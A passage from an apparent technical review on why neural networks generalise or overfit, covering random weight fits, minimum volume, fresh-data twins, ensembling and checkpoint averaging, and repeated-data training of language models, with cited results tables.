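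Training set size also can't fully explain why these results differ from the high-entropy advantage. Yang and colleagues found random fits eight points ahead of SGD with 250 digits, whereas Pakman and colleagues found them 16.6 points behind gradient descent with 300. The networks were very different, with 362 continuous weights in Yang's and 75,958 binary weights in Pakman's.

Network size may explain much of the conflict. A network with 362 weights has little spare capacity for bad fits to 250 images, and the advantage of random fits faded when the network was wider. The results on width from Peleg and Hein and from Alexander and colleagues also support this explanation. But it is tentative, because doubling the width of one layer in the binary networks usually raised the accuracy of random fits slightly.

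### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation of generalisation. If the network and training set stay the same but the rule that labels new images changes, the same random fits might generalise badly. Whether solutions that generalise occupy a large volume therefore depends on the test data, and it explains little to say that networks generalise because most of their solutions do.

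Simplicity bias avoids this problem because it is a property of the architecture that can be measured without test images. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and randomly drawn networks compute some functions far more often than others. The most common functions tend to be simple, meaning that they have a short description. On this account, solutions that generalise take up a large volume of weight space when the true rule is also simple. For example, most deep matrix products are close to rank one, and the target had rank one.

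A short calculation shows how simplicity leads to generalisation without an optimiser. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the true rule exactly. With correct labels, such a draw always fits the training data, so Guess and Check stops after at most 1/p draws on average. A wrong function with error rate ε fits n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn). Among 1/p draws, the expected number of functions with that error rate that fit by luck is at most about e^(−εn)/p. That number is small once ε is well above

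ln(1/p)/n

Suppose the probability p that randomly drawn weights fit all 1,000 training examples is 2^−100. The error figure, ln(1/p) divided by the number of examples, is then about 7%, so Guess and Check would generalise well, although it might need 10^30 draws. Wilson's guarantee contains a similar term, ln(1/P).

Madhow and Wang explain why p can be large enough to be useful. If a small network computes the true rule, a large network can contain a copy of it in a huge number of ways, because the neurons it doesn't need can have many different weights. With continuous weights, an exact copy has probability zero, so they prove that slightly altered copies still compute almost the same function. For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error of a random perfect fit to clean data is at most of order

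w·d·W·D/n

apart from logarithmic terms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. A small network of width 5 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10 gives a numerator of 150,000. The large network has around 9 million weights, so the guarantee needs far less data than its size would suggest. But the bound grows in proportion to W, and it doesn't show that random fits match trained networks.

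The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the optimiser's role. Simplicity bias predicts that randomly sampled weights which fit the training data should often generalise. Experiments still have to determine how much gradient descent improves on them.

### Better minima that the data did not locate

Some arguments for the path view start from the existence of better minima. If other weights fit the same training data and do much better on new data, training seems to have failed to find them. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it still fitted them all and generalised much better. The narrow network was therefore capable of good solutions, and they ask whether a different optimiser could find them.

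Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, investigated why training on a small dataset doesn't find such solutions. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets. A minimum found with all 60,000 MNIST training images also fits any 60 of them, so a network trained on only those 60 could in principle reach it.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy, trained on all the data | Test accuracy, trained on 0.1% |
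|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| Digits | Convolutional | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Clothing | Fully connected | 88.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 75.5% | 23.0% |

Fan and colleagues then estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each minimum, using only the small dataset to calculate the loss. They moved away from each minimum in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the training loss passed 0.1. In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N, so small differences in distance produce enormous differences in volume. With 10,000 weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction is about 10^43 times as large.

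On digits and CIFAR10, the minima found by training on a small dataset had much larger volumes than the better minima found with more data. Fan and colleagues propose that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes. Adding data shrinks poor minima faster than good ones, until a good one is the largest and training finds it.

The better minimum exists, but the training that reached it used up to 59,940 extra correct labels, so its existence doesn't show that training on the original 60 images could have found it. Its existence is also unsurprising, because a large enough network can produce any labels on the training and test images together. Some weights would score 100% on both sets even if every label were random. If the existence of such weights were enough to attribute a failure to the training path, even a failure that no training method could avoid would count as a product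 of that path.

Showing that the training path was at fault requires a procedure that reaches a better minimum from the original data. Momentum did this on CIFAR10, as did a smaller starting scale on the 16 digits. A minimum found with extra labels doesn't show that the path was at fault, just as a bad minimum found with a poisoned loss doesn't show that ordinary training would end there.

The volume estimates are approximate. They include only points that can be reached in a straight line from the minimum without the loss passing the threshold, and one unusually long direction can dominate the average. The true volume may even be infinite, because in some networks one layer's weights can grow while the next layer's shrink without changing the function. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids infinite volumes by weighting each region by the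 probability that the initial weights fall in it. These problems matter less for digits and CIFAR10, where the differences were very large.

They matter more for a spiral-shaped classification task and for modular arithmetic. On the larger training sets for these tasks, training sometimes found a smaller minimum than it did with still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima of similar quality could together have a large volume. That is possible, but they did not count the minima, and the suggestion makes the volume hypothesis harder to refute.

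Modular arithmetic also shows that training can reach a good minimum even when its volume is small. Fan and colleagues trained a network on about a third of the equations. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs without adding equations, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume of the minimum shrank steadily and test accuracy rose dramatically.

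## Tests with fresh data, averaged weights and ensembles

To measure how much a limited dataset worsens a network's performance, researchers can repeat the training with new examples at every step. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) did this with image classifiers in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. One network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 images. Another, with the same architecture, optimiser and step sizes, made a single pass through 5 million images. Both took about 39,000 steps, so they differed only in whether the images repeated.

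CIFAR10 is too small for this, so they built a substitute. A diffusion model generated 6 million images resembling CIFAR10 photographs, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. They then split the test error of the network that reuses its images into two parts:

test error = test error of the fresh-data twin + gap between the two networks

The usual split of test error into training error and generalisation gap explains little about a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the gap then equals the test error.

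If limited data causes a poor score, the network that reuses images should score worse than the one trained on fresh images, since only the first can fit the chance patterns of one small sample. If the two networks keep scoring about the same, the score depends on how much this architecture and optimiser can learn in that number of steps rather than on the small sample, which is closer to the path view.

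### How long the twins stay together

Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both networks once the network that reused images misclassified fewer than 1% of its training images. They compared soft error, which is 1 minus the probability a network gives to the correct label, averaged over the test images.

| Networks | Reused images | Fresh images | Soft error at the stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
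| ResNet-18, fully connected network, vision transformer | 50,000 for 100 epochs | 5 million, one pass | Close for all three |
| 500 random convolutional networks, 70,000 to 5.5 million weights | 50,000 for 100 epochs | 5 million, one pass | Often within 3% |
| Several ImageNet architectures, sorting dogs from birds | 10,000 for 120 epochs | 155,000 for under 8 epochs | Close |

The dog and bird images are real photographs. There were too few for a single pass, so the twin trained on each one several times with different cropping and flipping.

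A fully connected network with 1.17 billion weights can compute every function that a certain convolutional network with 6.6 million weights can. Both nearly fitted the 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. Speed of learning accounts for most of this difference, which is usually attributed to SGD leading the convolutional network to a better minimum. The convolutional network also learned much faster from fresh images, where there was no fixed training set to fit, and each network's test curve was nearly the same whether it trained on fresh images or on the fixed set.

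Once the network that reuses images runs out of errors to correct, it hardly changes, while the network trained on fresh images keeps improving. A larger training set helps mainly by delaying this point, though it also narrows the gap between the two networks beforehand. Cropping and flipping the images had a similar effect for a ResNet-18. It made little difference to the network trained on fresh images but let the other learn for longer before it ran out of errors. The gap that opens after this point fits the view that overfitting is a failure to generalise, because the network trained on fresh images improves only by seeing images that the other never gets.

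Test loss behaved very differently from soft error. It diverged drastically between the twins, because the network that reused images became ever more confident.

Soft error also hides some of the harm from wrong labels. With two classes and 20% wrong labels, a network that copies the nearest label with full confidence has an ordinary error and a soft error of 32%. A well-trained twin has an ordinary error of only 20%, but it gives the true class a probability of 0.8, so its soft error is also 32% and the gap in soft error is zero. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft error partly because the gap in ordinary error would never close on noisy data.

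A small gap can also occur when neither network generalises. If every label is random, both networks do no better than chance and the gap is again zero. Because the twins use the same optimiser, comparing them can't show whether a different optimiser would have led to more learning from the original 50,000 images.

A model trained on reused data and its fresh-data twin also perform differently in many of the cases where people worry about overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps between the twins' test errors when samples were small and when images weren't cropped and flipped, and they found that the gap can be large when test error rises and falls again. In a linear regression with 1,000 inputs and only 20 examples, the fresh-data model did much better. Their main result therefore applies to image classifiers that train without trouble. When test error rises, a fresh-data twin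 can help find the cause. If the twin keeps improving over the same steps, reusing the data caused the rise.

### Overfitted checkpoints that combine well

Combining networks can change the picture without any new training data. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, asked whether a checkpoint (the weights saved at some point in training) that looks overfitted is really less useful. They applied three treatments after training:

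- Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of each weight over all the epochs of a run so far, which gives one network of the original size.
- Ensembling averages the class scores of eight networks from separate runs.

They then compared two stopping rules. One picks the epoch at which single networks have the lowest validation error, and the other picks the epoch at which the combined predictor does. If late training adds the same mistakes to every network, as the failure view suggests, both rules should pick an early epoch. If it adds mistakes that differ between runs or epochs, the combined predictor can keep improving while the single networks get worse.

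Most of the tests used CIFAR-10-N, which has the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from three human annotators. One set of labels comes from a single annotator per image, and 17% are wrong. The "worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one, so 40% are wrong. The test labels are equally noisy. In the table, the combined predictor uses all three treatments. The first epoch in each pair is the average choice for single networks, and the second is the choice for the combined predictor.

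| Data | Wrong labels | Epochs | Error of single networks | Error of combined predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, original labels | About 0% | 92, 96 | 9.75%, 9.82% | 8.30%, 8.24% |
| CIFAR10, one annotator | 17% | 22, 67 | 28.63%, 31.58% | 24.80%, 23.50% |
| CIFAR10, worst labels | 40% | 10, 24 | 46.84%, 49.67% | 44.30%, 42.88% |
| Satellite photographs, shifted test set | Few | 3, 50 | 49.32%, 50.08% | 46.74%, 41.56% |
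| Reddit discussions, 11 forums | Not measured | 17, 64 | 51.78%, 55.85% | 50.34%, 51.26% |

With the worst labels, single networks lost 2.8 percentage points between epochs 10 and 24, while the combined predictor gained 1.4. A classifier that always gave the true label would have an error of about 40% on these test labels, so an error of 42.88% leaves little room for improvement. The satellite photographs have few labelling mistakes, but a building's purpose is often unclear from above. On these photographs, 47 extra epochs improved the combined predictor by more than five points but made single networks slightly worse.

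The effect also changes which networks look best. On the satellite photographs, a constant step size produced the worst single networks and the best combined ones. With the worst CIFAR10 labels, the best width was about 10 for a single network and about 50 for a combined predictor, on the scale that Ranjan and colleagues used.

They found the same reversal when fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on 8,850 conversations. Single models predicted the next word fragment wrongly 32.84% of the time. Combining the models from the epochs where they did best individually lowered this to 30.16%, and combining them from a later epoch lowered it to 28.93%.

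Reversal does not always occur. On the Reddit discussions, the later epoch chosen on validation data did worse on the test set. With clean labels, strong regularisation or plentiful data, single networks may keep improving, and the two selection rules then work about equally well.

### Which errors averaging removes

For squared error, there is an exact account of what an average can fix. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the expected error of an average of E models as

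error of the average = shared part + (error of one model − shared part)/E

The shared part of the error is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. If both predictions are too high by 0.3, the product is 0.09, and their average is still too high by 0.3. If one is too high by 0.3 and the other too low by 0.3, averaging cancels the errors.

| Stage of training | Shared part | Part that differs between models | Error of one model | Error of an average of eight |
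|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.206 |
| Late | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The later models are individually worse, but most of their added error differs from model to model. The error they share has shrunk because they have also kept learning.

Yang and colleagues measured this growth in small language models trained repeatedly on the same 20 million tokens (word fragments). The part of the validation loss that averaging can remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. In separate runs, larger ensembles reached their lowest loss later. The fitted trend implies that an ensemble of four models should train for about 1.45 times as many epochs as one model.

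In their theory, which uses a simplified model with noiseless targets and exactly as many weights as examples, only the part that differs between models grows without limit late in training. This supports the path view less than it seems to, because the models also have different random features. They therefore differ partly because of how each one represents its inputs, and not only because of its route through training.

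When some training labels are wrong, weight averaging helps partly by undoing the network's fit to them. Ranjan and colleagues found that a network's predictions switched class between epochs about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on correctly labelled ones. During the period of reversal, the averaged weights fitted more of the correct labels than the latest checkpoint did, and fewer of the wrong ones. Averaging therefore improved the network by leaving more of the noise unfitted, not by finding a better way to interpolate. Early stopping also leaves noise unfitted, but averaging keeps what the network learned later.

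Averaging helps much less when wrong labels lead every network to the same mistake. In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023) trained groups of five networks on CIFAR10 with two kinds of label noise: random noise, which could change a label to any other class, and consistent noise, which gave all mislabelled examples of a class the same wrong label. They compared an ordinary vote among the five final networks with a vote that counts every network's prediction at every epoch.

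| CIFAR10, 40% noise | Test accuracy of one network | Vote of five final networks | Vote over all networks and epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.7% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| Consistent | 59.7% | 64.0% | 85.6% |

The ordinary vote gains 10.8 points under random noise but only 4.3 under consistent noise. Under random noise, networks that misclassify a photograph tend to give different wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with only a few votes. Under consistent noise, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

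The vote over all epochs does far better because it includes networks that had not yet fitted the wrong labels, so it is partly a form of early stopping. But it often beat the best epoch of the ordinary ensemble, so the later networks must have helped too.

These results also show that nearly equal test error across repeated runs is weaker evidence for the failure view than it seems. Two networks that each get 30% of photographs wrong may get different photographs wrong, and only comparing their individual predictions or combining them in an ensemble would reveal the difference.

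### Test images that a network forgets

A steady accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, define the forget fraction of an epoch as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly then but gets wrong at the end of training. If L is the share it gets wrong at that epoch but right at the end, and F is the forget fraction,

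final accuracy = accuracy at that epoch + L − F

Suppose a network classifies 70% of test images correctly halfway through training. It later learns another 9% and forgets 4%, so it finishes at 75%. Its accuracy may never have fallen, but it has lost 4% of the images. Stern, Corn and Weinshall call this local overfitting. (Earlier work by Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgotten training examples, which reveal how a network memorises but not how it generalises.)

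They found forgetting in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with ordinary labels on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet. On ImageNet, three sizes of one architecture had similar accuracy, but forgetting was greater in the larger ones. It was also greater when networks trained on only 10% of CIFAR-100. Both trends match what classical theory predicts for overfitting, even though the overfitting was not visible in overall accuracy.

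The measure also shows that when test accuracy on noisy data recovered during double descent over training time, most of the images the network newly got right were not the ones it had forgotten. A network can therefore return to its earlier accuracy while classifying a different set of images correctly.

Some apparent forgetting is chance. If 10% of test images are so ambiguous that the network classifies each one correctly half the time, independently at every epoch, it will get a quarter of them right at any given earlier epoch and wrong at the end. The forget fraction will then be 2.5%, even though the network has not become worse at classifying them.

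Picking the best of many checkpoints makes this worse, as *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out for language models. If a model has a constant 50% chance of solving a problem, and researchers test it ten times at each of 20 checkpoints, its best score will average about 79%. Compared with that, its usual score of around 50% will look like substantial forgetting. Scores on language tasks fluctuate between checkpoints during pretraining, and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tests averaging or voting over as many as 20 neighbouring checkpoints to reduce this.

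Chance does not seem to explain everything that Stern, Corn and Weinshall found. For much of training, a network had correctly classified many of the images it got wrong at the end, and there is no obvious reason why random changes in predictions would make larger networks forget more.

If the network had found the right answers and then lost them, as the path view suggests, its old checkpoints should be able to restore them. To test this, Stern, Corn and Weinshall combined checkpoints from a single run:

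1. Find the epoch with the largest forget fraction.
2. Average the class probabilities from that epoch and its two neighbours.
3. Mix the result with the final network's probabilities, using the proportion that gives the best validation accuracy.
4. Treat the mixture as the new predictor and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

They also distilled the mixture by training a new network to imitate its probabilities. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18s. The single network is from the epoch that did best on validation data, and the 20% and 40% noise is consistent.

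| Data | Single network | Ensemble of separate runs | Mixture of checkpoints | Distilled mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary labels | 78.85% | 82.13% | 79.36% | 80.29% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% noise | 67.07% | 73.89% | 74.58% | 74.96% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% noise | 49.95% | 55.18% | 63.37% | 63.40% |
| Small ImageNet, ordinary labels | 65.30% | 71.88% | 68.33% | 69.96% |

With 40% label noise, combining old checkpoints from one run recovered 13.4 points of accuracy, far more than an ensemble of separate runs. The separate networks had learned many of the same wrong answers, which the old checkpoints had not yet learned. With ordinary labels, the ensemble of separate runs gained more, which suggests that errors peculiar to each run lowered these networks' accuracy more than forgetting did. On full ImageNet, the mixture of checkpoints added between 0.8 and 1.3 points across four architectures,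 in line with the gain of about one point that *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) reported for an earlier version of the method.

In the noisy-label experiments, the validation images were half of the test set and had clean labels, so the checkpoints and proportions were chosen using correct labels that the training set lacked. The single network's best epoch was chosen in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't depend on the noisy training set alone. Stern, Corn and Weinshall report that using part of the training data for validation instead did not harm the results.

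### Whether a good ensemble excuses its members

An ensemble is a different predictor from the networks in it. With the worst CIFAR10 labels, single networks at epoch 24 disagreed with about half of the test labels, and a developer who deployed one of them would get that error rate however well an ensemble of eight performed. The average may even be a function that no single network of that size could compute. Since every member learned from the same training data, a good ensemble shows that the data contained enough information for a better predictor, but not that the members themselves had generalised.

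This objection applies less to weight averaging, which produces a single network of the same size from a single run. With the worst labels, the best individual checkpoint had an error of 46.84% and the best weight average 44.14%. Better weights could therefore be obtained from an ordinary run, which directly supports the path view. But the effect is often small. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested weight averaging on seven combinations of architecture and dataset and found that it sped up training considerably but improved generalisation only mildly.

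Distillation also shows that the improvement doesn't require a larger model. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a single ResNet-18 trained to imitate the mixture of checkpoints scored 63.4%, against 49.95% for one trained on the labels as usual. Imitation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a ResNet-18 that imitated an ensemble of separate runs reached only 56.84%.

However, distillation changes the objective. The new network's loss depended mostly on matching the mixture's probabilities and only slightly on the original labels, so training pushed it much less towards fitting the wrong labels. The result is therefore also consistent with the failure view.

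In language models, too, a good ensemble may need members that are individually overfitted. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens and estimated the loss that an ensemble would approach as they added members. The estimate was 3.34 with the settings that were best for a single model. It fell to 3.27 when they used more epochs and less weight decay, even though these changes made each model worse by itself. They also distilled an ensemble of eight into one model of the original size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model.

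## Repeated data in language-model training

Developers trained most large language models on each piece of text about once, so the models had little opportunity to memorise it. Developers are now returning to many passes over the same text because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that developers will use up most high-quality human writing within a few years. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that data are already scarce in some areas, including medicine, mathematics and languages other than English.

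In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training for equally long on fresh text. Their formula, which Ni and colleagues restate, converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U + U·K·(1 − e^(−k/K))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of passes after the first, and K is a constant fitted to experiments. The first few repeats add almost as much as new tokens would, and later ones add less and less. The formula cannot describe overfitting, because extra passes never raise the validation loss it predicts.

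### How many passes help

To measure the cost of repetition, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained for equally long on fresh text. For a model with N weights, the extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

extra loss = 0.0203·(k·N/U)^1.07

With five unique tokens per weight, the loss penalty from repetition is about 0.012 bits per byte after four passes, which agrees with the 2023 finding, and about 0.066 after sixteen.

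On a fixed dataset, larger models overfit sooner. With 1 billion unique tokens, validation loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million weights and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of web text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes stayed near 4. This dependence on the amount of text per weight fits the view that overfitting is a failure to generalise.

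The order of the repeats also mattered, which supports the path view. Chai and Xiong trained some models on the whole dataset several times, and others on one portion several times in a row before moving to the next. The models were the same size and were trained on the same text equally often, but consecutive repetition raised validation loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between loss on training text and on new text, so a small generalisation gap can accompany worse predictions.

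Weight decay, which these models lacked, would probably have made them more tolerant of repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduced the fitted penalty for overfitting by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for repeated text was 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, larger models kept improving on the same text instead of overfitting. Their methods, which included ensembling, also improved benchmark results by 9%, so the gain was not limited to the loss.

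Averaging several models can also be a better use of computing power than training a larger one. Yang and colleagues found that single models reached their lowest validation loss after 9 to 14 passes over datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four had a loss per token 0.16 lower than that of one model twice as wide trained with the same computing power.

### Benchmark scores after the loss turns upward

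Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* describes an autoregressive model with 1 billion weights that trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

The benchmarks count an answer as right if the model gives the correct option a higher likelihood than the alternatives. As validation loss rose, both the correct and the incorrect options became less likely, but the drop was larger for the incorrect ones. If the penalty on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the penalty on the best alternative rises from 2.6 to 3.6, the gap between them grows from 0.6 to 1.1. The model then separates right from wrong better, even though it gives the right answer a lower probability. Here again,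 cross-entropy gets worse without a loss of accuracy.

In other experiments in the same paper, autoregressive models with 8 billion weights did worse on the benchmarks than those with 1 billion when both were trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. The paper also notes that accuracy falls with enough repetition, though usually much later than the loss rises, and gives 192 epochs on 0.5 billion tokens as an example.

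Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, found a much larger decline. They trained models with 470 million weights on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats, and averaged the scores on nine tasks. A score of 0 matches random guessing, and 100 is perfect. The last column shows models that were also trained to fill in hidden words.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Next-token prediction only | Both objectives |
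|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | About 250 million | 9.4 | 19.1 |

Models in the lower rows had less unique text as well as more repetition, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. But during the autoregressive model's 128-pass run, the benchmark score rose quickly and then fell, although the amount of unique text stayed the same. Stopping earlier would have given a better model, as the path view predicts. Adding the second objective doubled the final score on the same text, so the usual objective was also partly responsible for the low score.

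### Why diffusion language models overfit later

A diffusion language model trains by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicting them from the visible tokens on both sides. When a passage is repeated, an autoregressive model gets the same prediction problems again, while a diffusion model usually gets new ones. In a ten-token passage, an autoregressive model always predicts each of the ten tokens from those before it, but a diffusion model can be given any of 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible tokens.

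In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, a diffusion model with 1 billion weights trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 33% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The autoregressive model used for comparison scored 41% and 29%. Guessing would give 25% on both tests. The diffusion model's scores were still improving when training ended.

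Diffusion language models do overfit eventually. From more than 20,000 training runs, Ni and colleagues estimated that the number of epochs before validation loss rises is proportional to

U^0.39 / N^0.55

According to the formula Ni and colleagues fitted, ten times as much text allows about 2.5 times as many epochs, while a model ten times as large can use less than a third as many. Image diffusion models also take longer to memorise larger datasets. For 1 billion weights and 1 billion tokens, the formula gives about 260 epochs, compared with about four for the autoregressive models of similar size that Chai and Xiong trained. The formula tends to overestimate the number of epochs. In a small share of the runs, validation loss showed double descent, and Ni and colleagues cut off the second peak before fitting.

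*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* estimates that a diffusion model needs at least 100 times as much computing power as an autoregressive one to reach its best performance. Varied inputs explain only part of diffusion's advantage, since randomly hiding 10% of an autoregressive model's input tokens improved its results but left them well below those of a diffusion model.

Chen and colleagues tested several ways of varying the training text for an ordinary autoregressive model. They evaluated every version on ordinary next-token prediction. The model had 150 million weights and the dataset only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the recommended amount for a model that size. With unvaried text, validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 of 100 and then rose for the rest of training.

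| Change to the training examples | Lowest validation loss | Epoch of lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Move a middle passage to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |
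| Replace 15%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.879 | 292 |

Delaying overfitting does not necessarily lower the best loss a model reaches. Raising the share of replaced tokens from 5% to 15% in the combined method moved the minimum loss from epoch 68 to epoch 292, but that minimum was higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that too many wrong tokens destroy the context the model needs to predict further ahead.

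These methods all change the training examples and sometimes the targets, so their success supports the failure view's claim that the original data and objective were inadequate. It is less clear how much they improve the model's abilities. On five benchmarks where guessing would average about 40%, the unmodified model scored 41.0% and the best version 43.3%. Chen and colleagues tested each version at or near its lowest loss, so these scores don't show whether accuracy fell when the loss later rose.

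### Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

Repetition has a more surprising effect when developers fine-tune a language model to reason. The training examples are reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that are often written by a stronger model and can run to thousands of tokens. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave every model 51,200 updates with one example per update. Each model's training set could be 51,200 examples used once, 400 examples used 128 times, or something in between.

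The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
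| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored between 12 and 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. As the number of epochs grew, training loss approached zero and the loss on 1,000 held-out traces rose substantially. Selecting the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have excluded the models with the best benchmark scores.

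But much of the improvement came from the models finishing more of their answers. They could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer cut off at that limit normally counted as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers across the benchmarks after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues also report a breakdown for GPQA, with four attempts at each of 198 questions.

| Epochs | Examples | Finished answers out of 792 | Correct answers | Accuracy among finished answers |
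|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

On GPQA, the number of correct answers tripled but accuracy among finished answers barely changed, so repetition mainly taught the model to reach an answer. The extra answers were still right more often than guessing would explain. Between 1 and 16 epochs, the model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, a rate of 39%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

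This comparison could hide an improvement in reasoning. If the model trained for one epoch finished mainly the easier questions, a model that finished nearly all the questions with similar accuracy would have done better. Comparing accuracy on the same questions, or requiring every model to answer before it ran out of space, would test this.

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on traces that ended in wrong answers. After 16 epochs, it scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% after training on correct traces. Its AIME scores were similar in both cases. They suggest that the wrong traces may have come from harder and more instructive problems. The result also fits the idea that fine-tuning taught the model to carry out and finish long solutions more than it taught new facts. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the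 structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number.

The benefit of repetition had limits for Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% at 8 epochs to 12.4% at 128, although that was still above the 8.4% it scored after one epoch. The number of examples also fell, from 6,400 to 400, so less varied data may explain part of the decline. The model predicted 96.1% of its training tokens correctly at 8 epochs and 99.9% at 16. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend increasing the number of epochs until a model has memorised its training tokens, but this would have meant training Qwen3-4B for slightly too many epochs.

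The effect of repetition also depends on the type of trace. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compared 64 epochs with a single epoch on about 6,000 shortened reasoning traces. Repetition improved accuracy with one shortening method and reduced it with another.

### Benchmarks unlike the training text

Rising validation loss alongside good benchmark scores has three possible interpretations, which lead to different predictions for tasks unlike the training text.

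| Reading | Prediction for unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Validation loss is the wrong measure | Scores hold steady or improve as the loss rises, but repetition has no special advantage over fresh examples |
| Repetition brings a real gain | A few examples repeated often give better scores than many examples used once, even after accounting for unfinished answers |
| Repetition does damage that appears later | Scores look good at first, then fall with more passes or after further training |

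Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, provide the most direct test. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone, then tested it on both mathematics and other subjects. Each training run in the table had 640 updates.

| Training | AIME mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
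| 20,000 examples once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 examples eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 examples eight times, in larger batches | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

With the same number of updates and the same batch size, training on 2,500 examples eight times improved coding and science performance more than training on 20,000 examples once. The training examples contained no coding or science problems to memorise, which suggests that the gain from repetition was real. More varied examples still helped when they were also repeated eight times.

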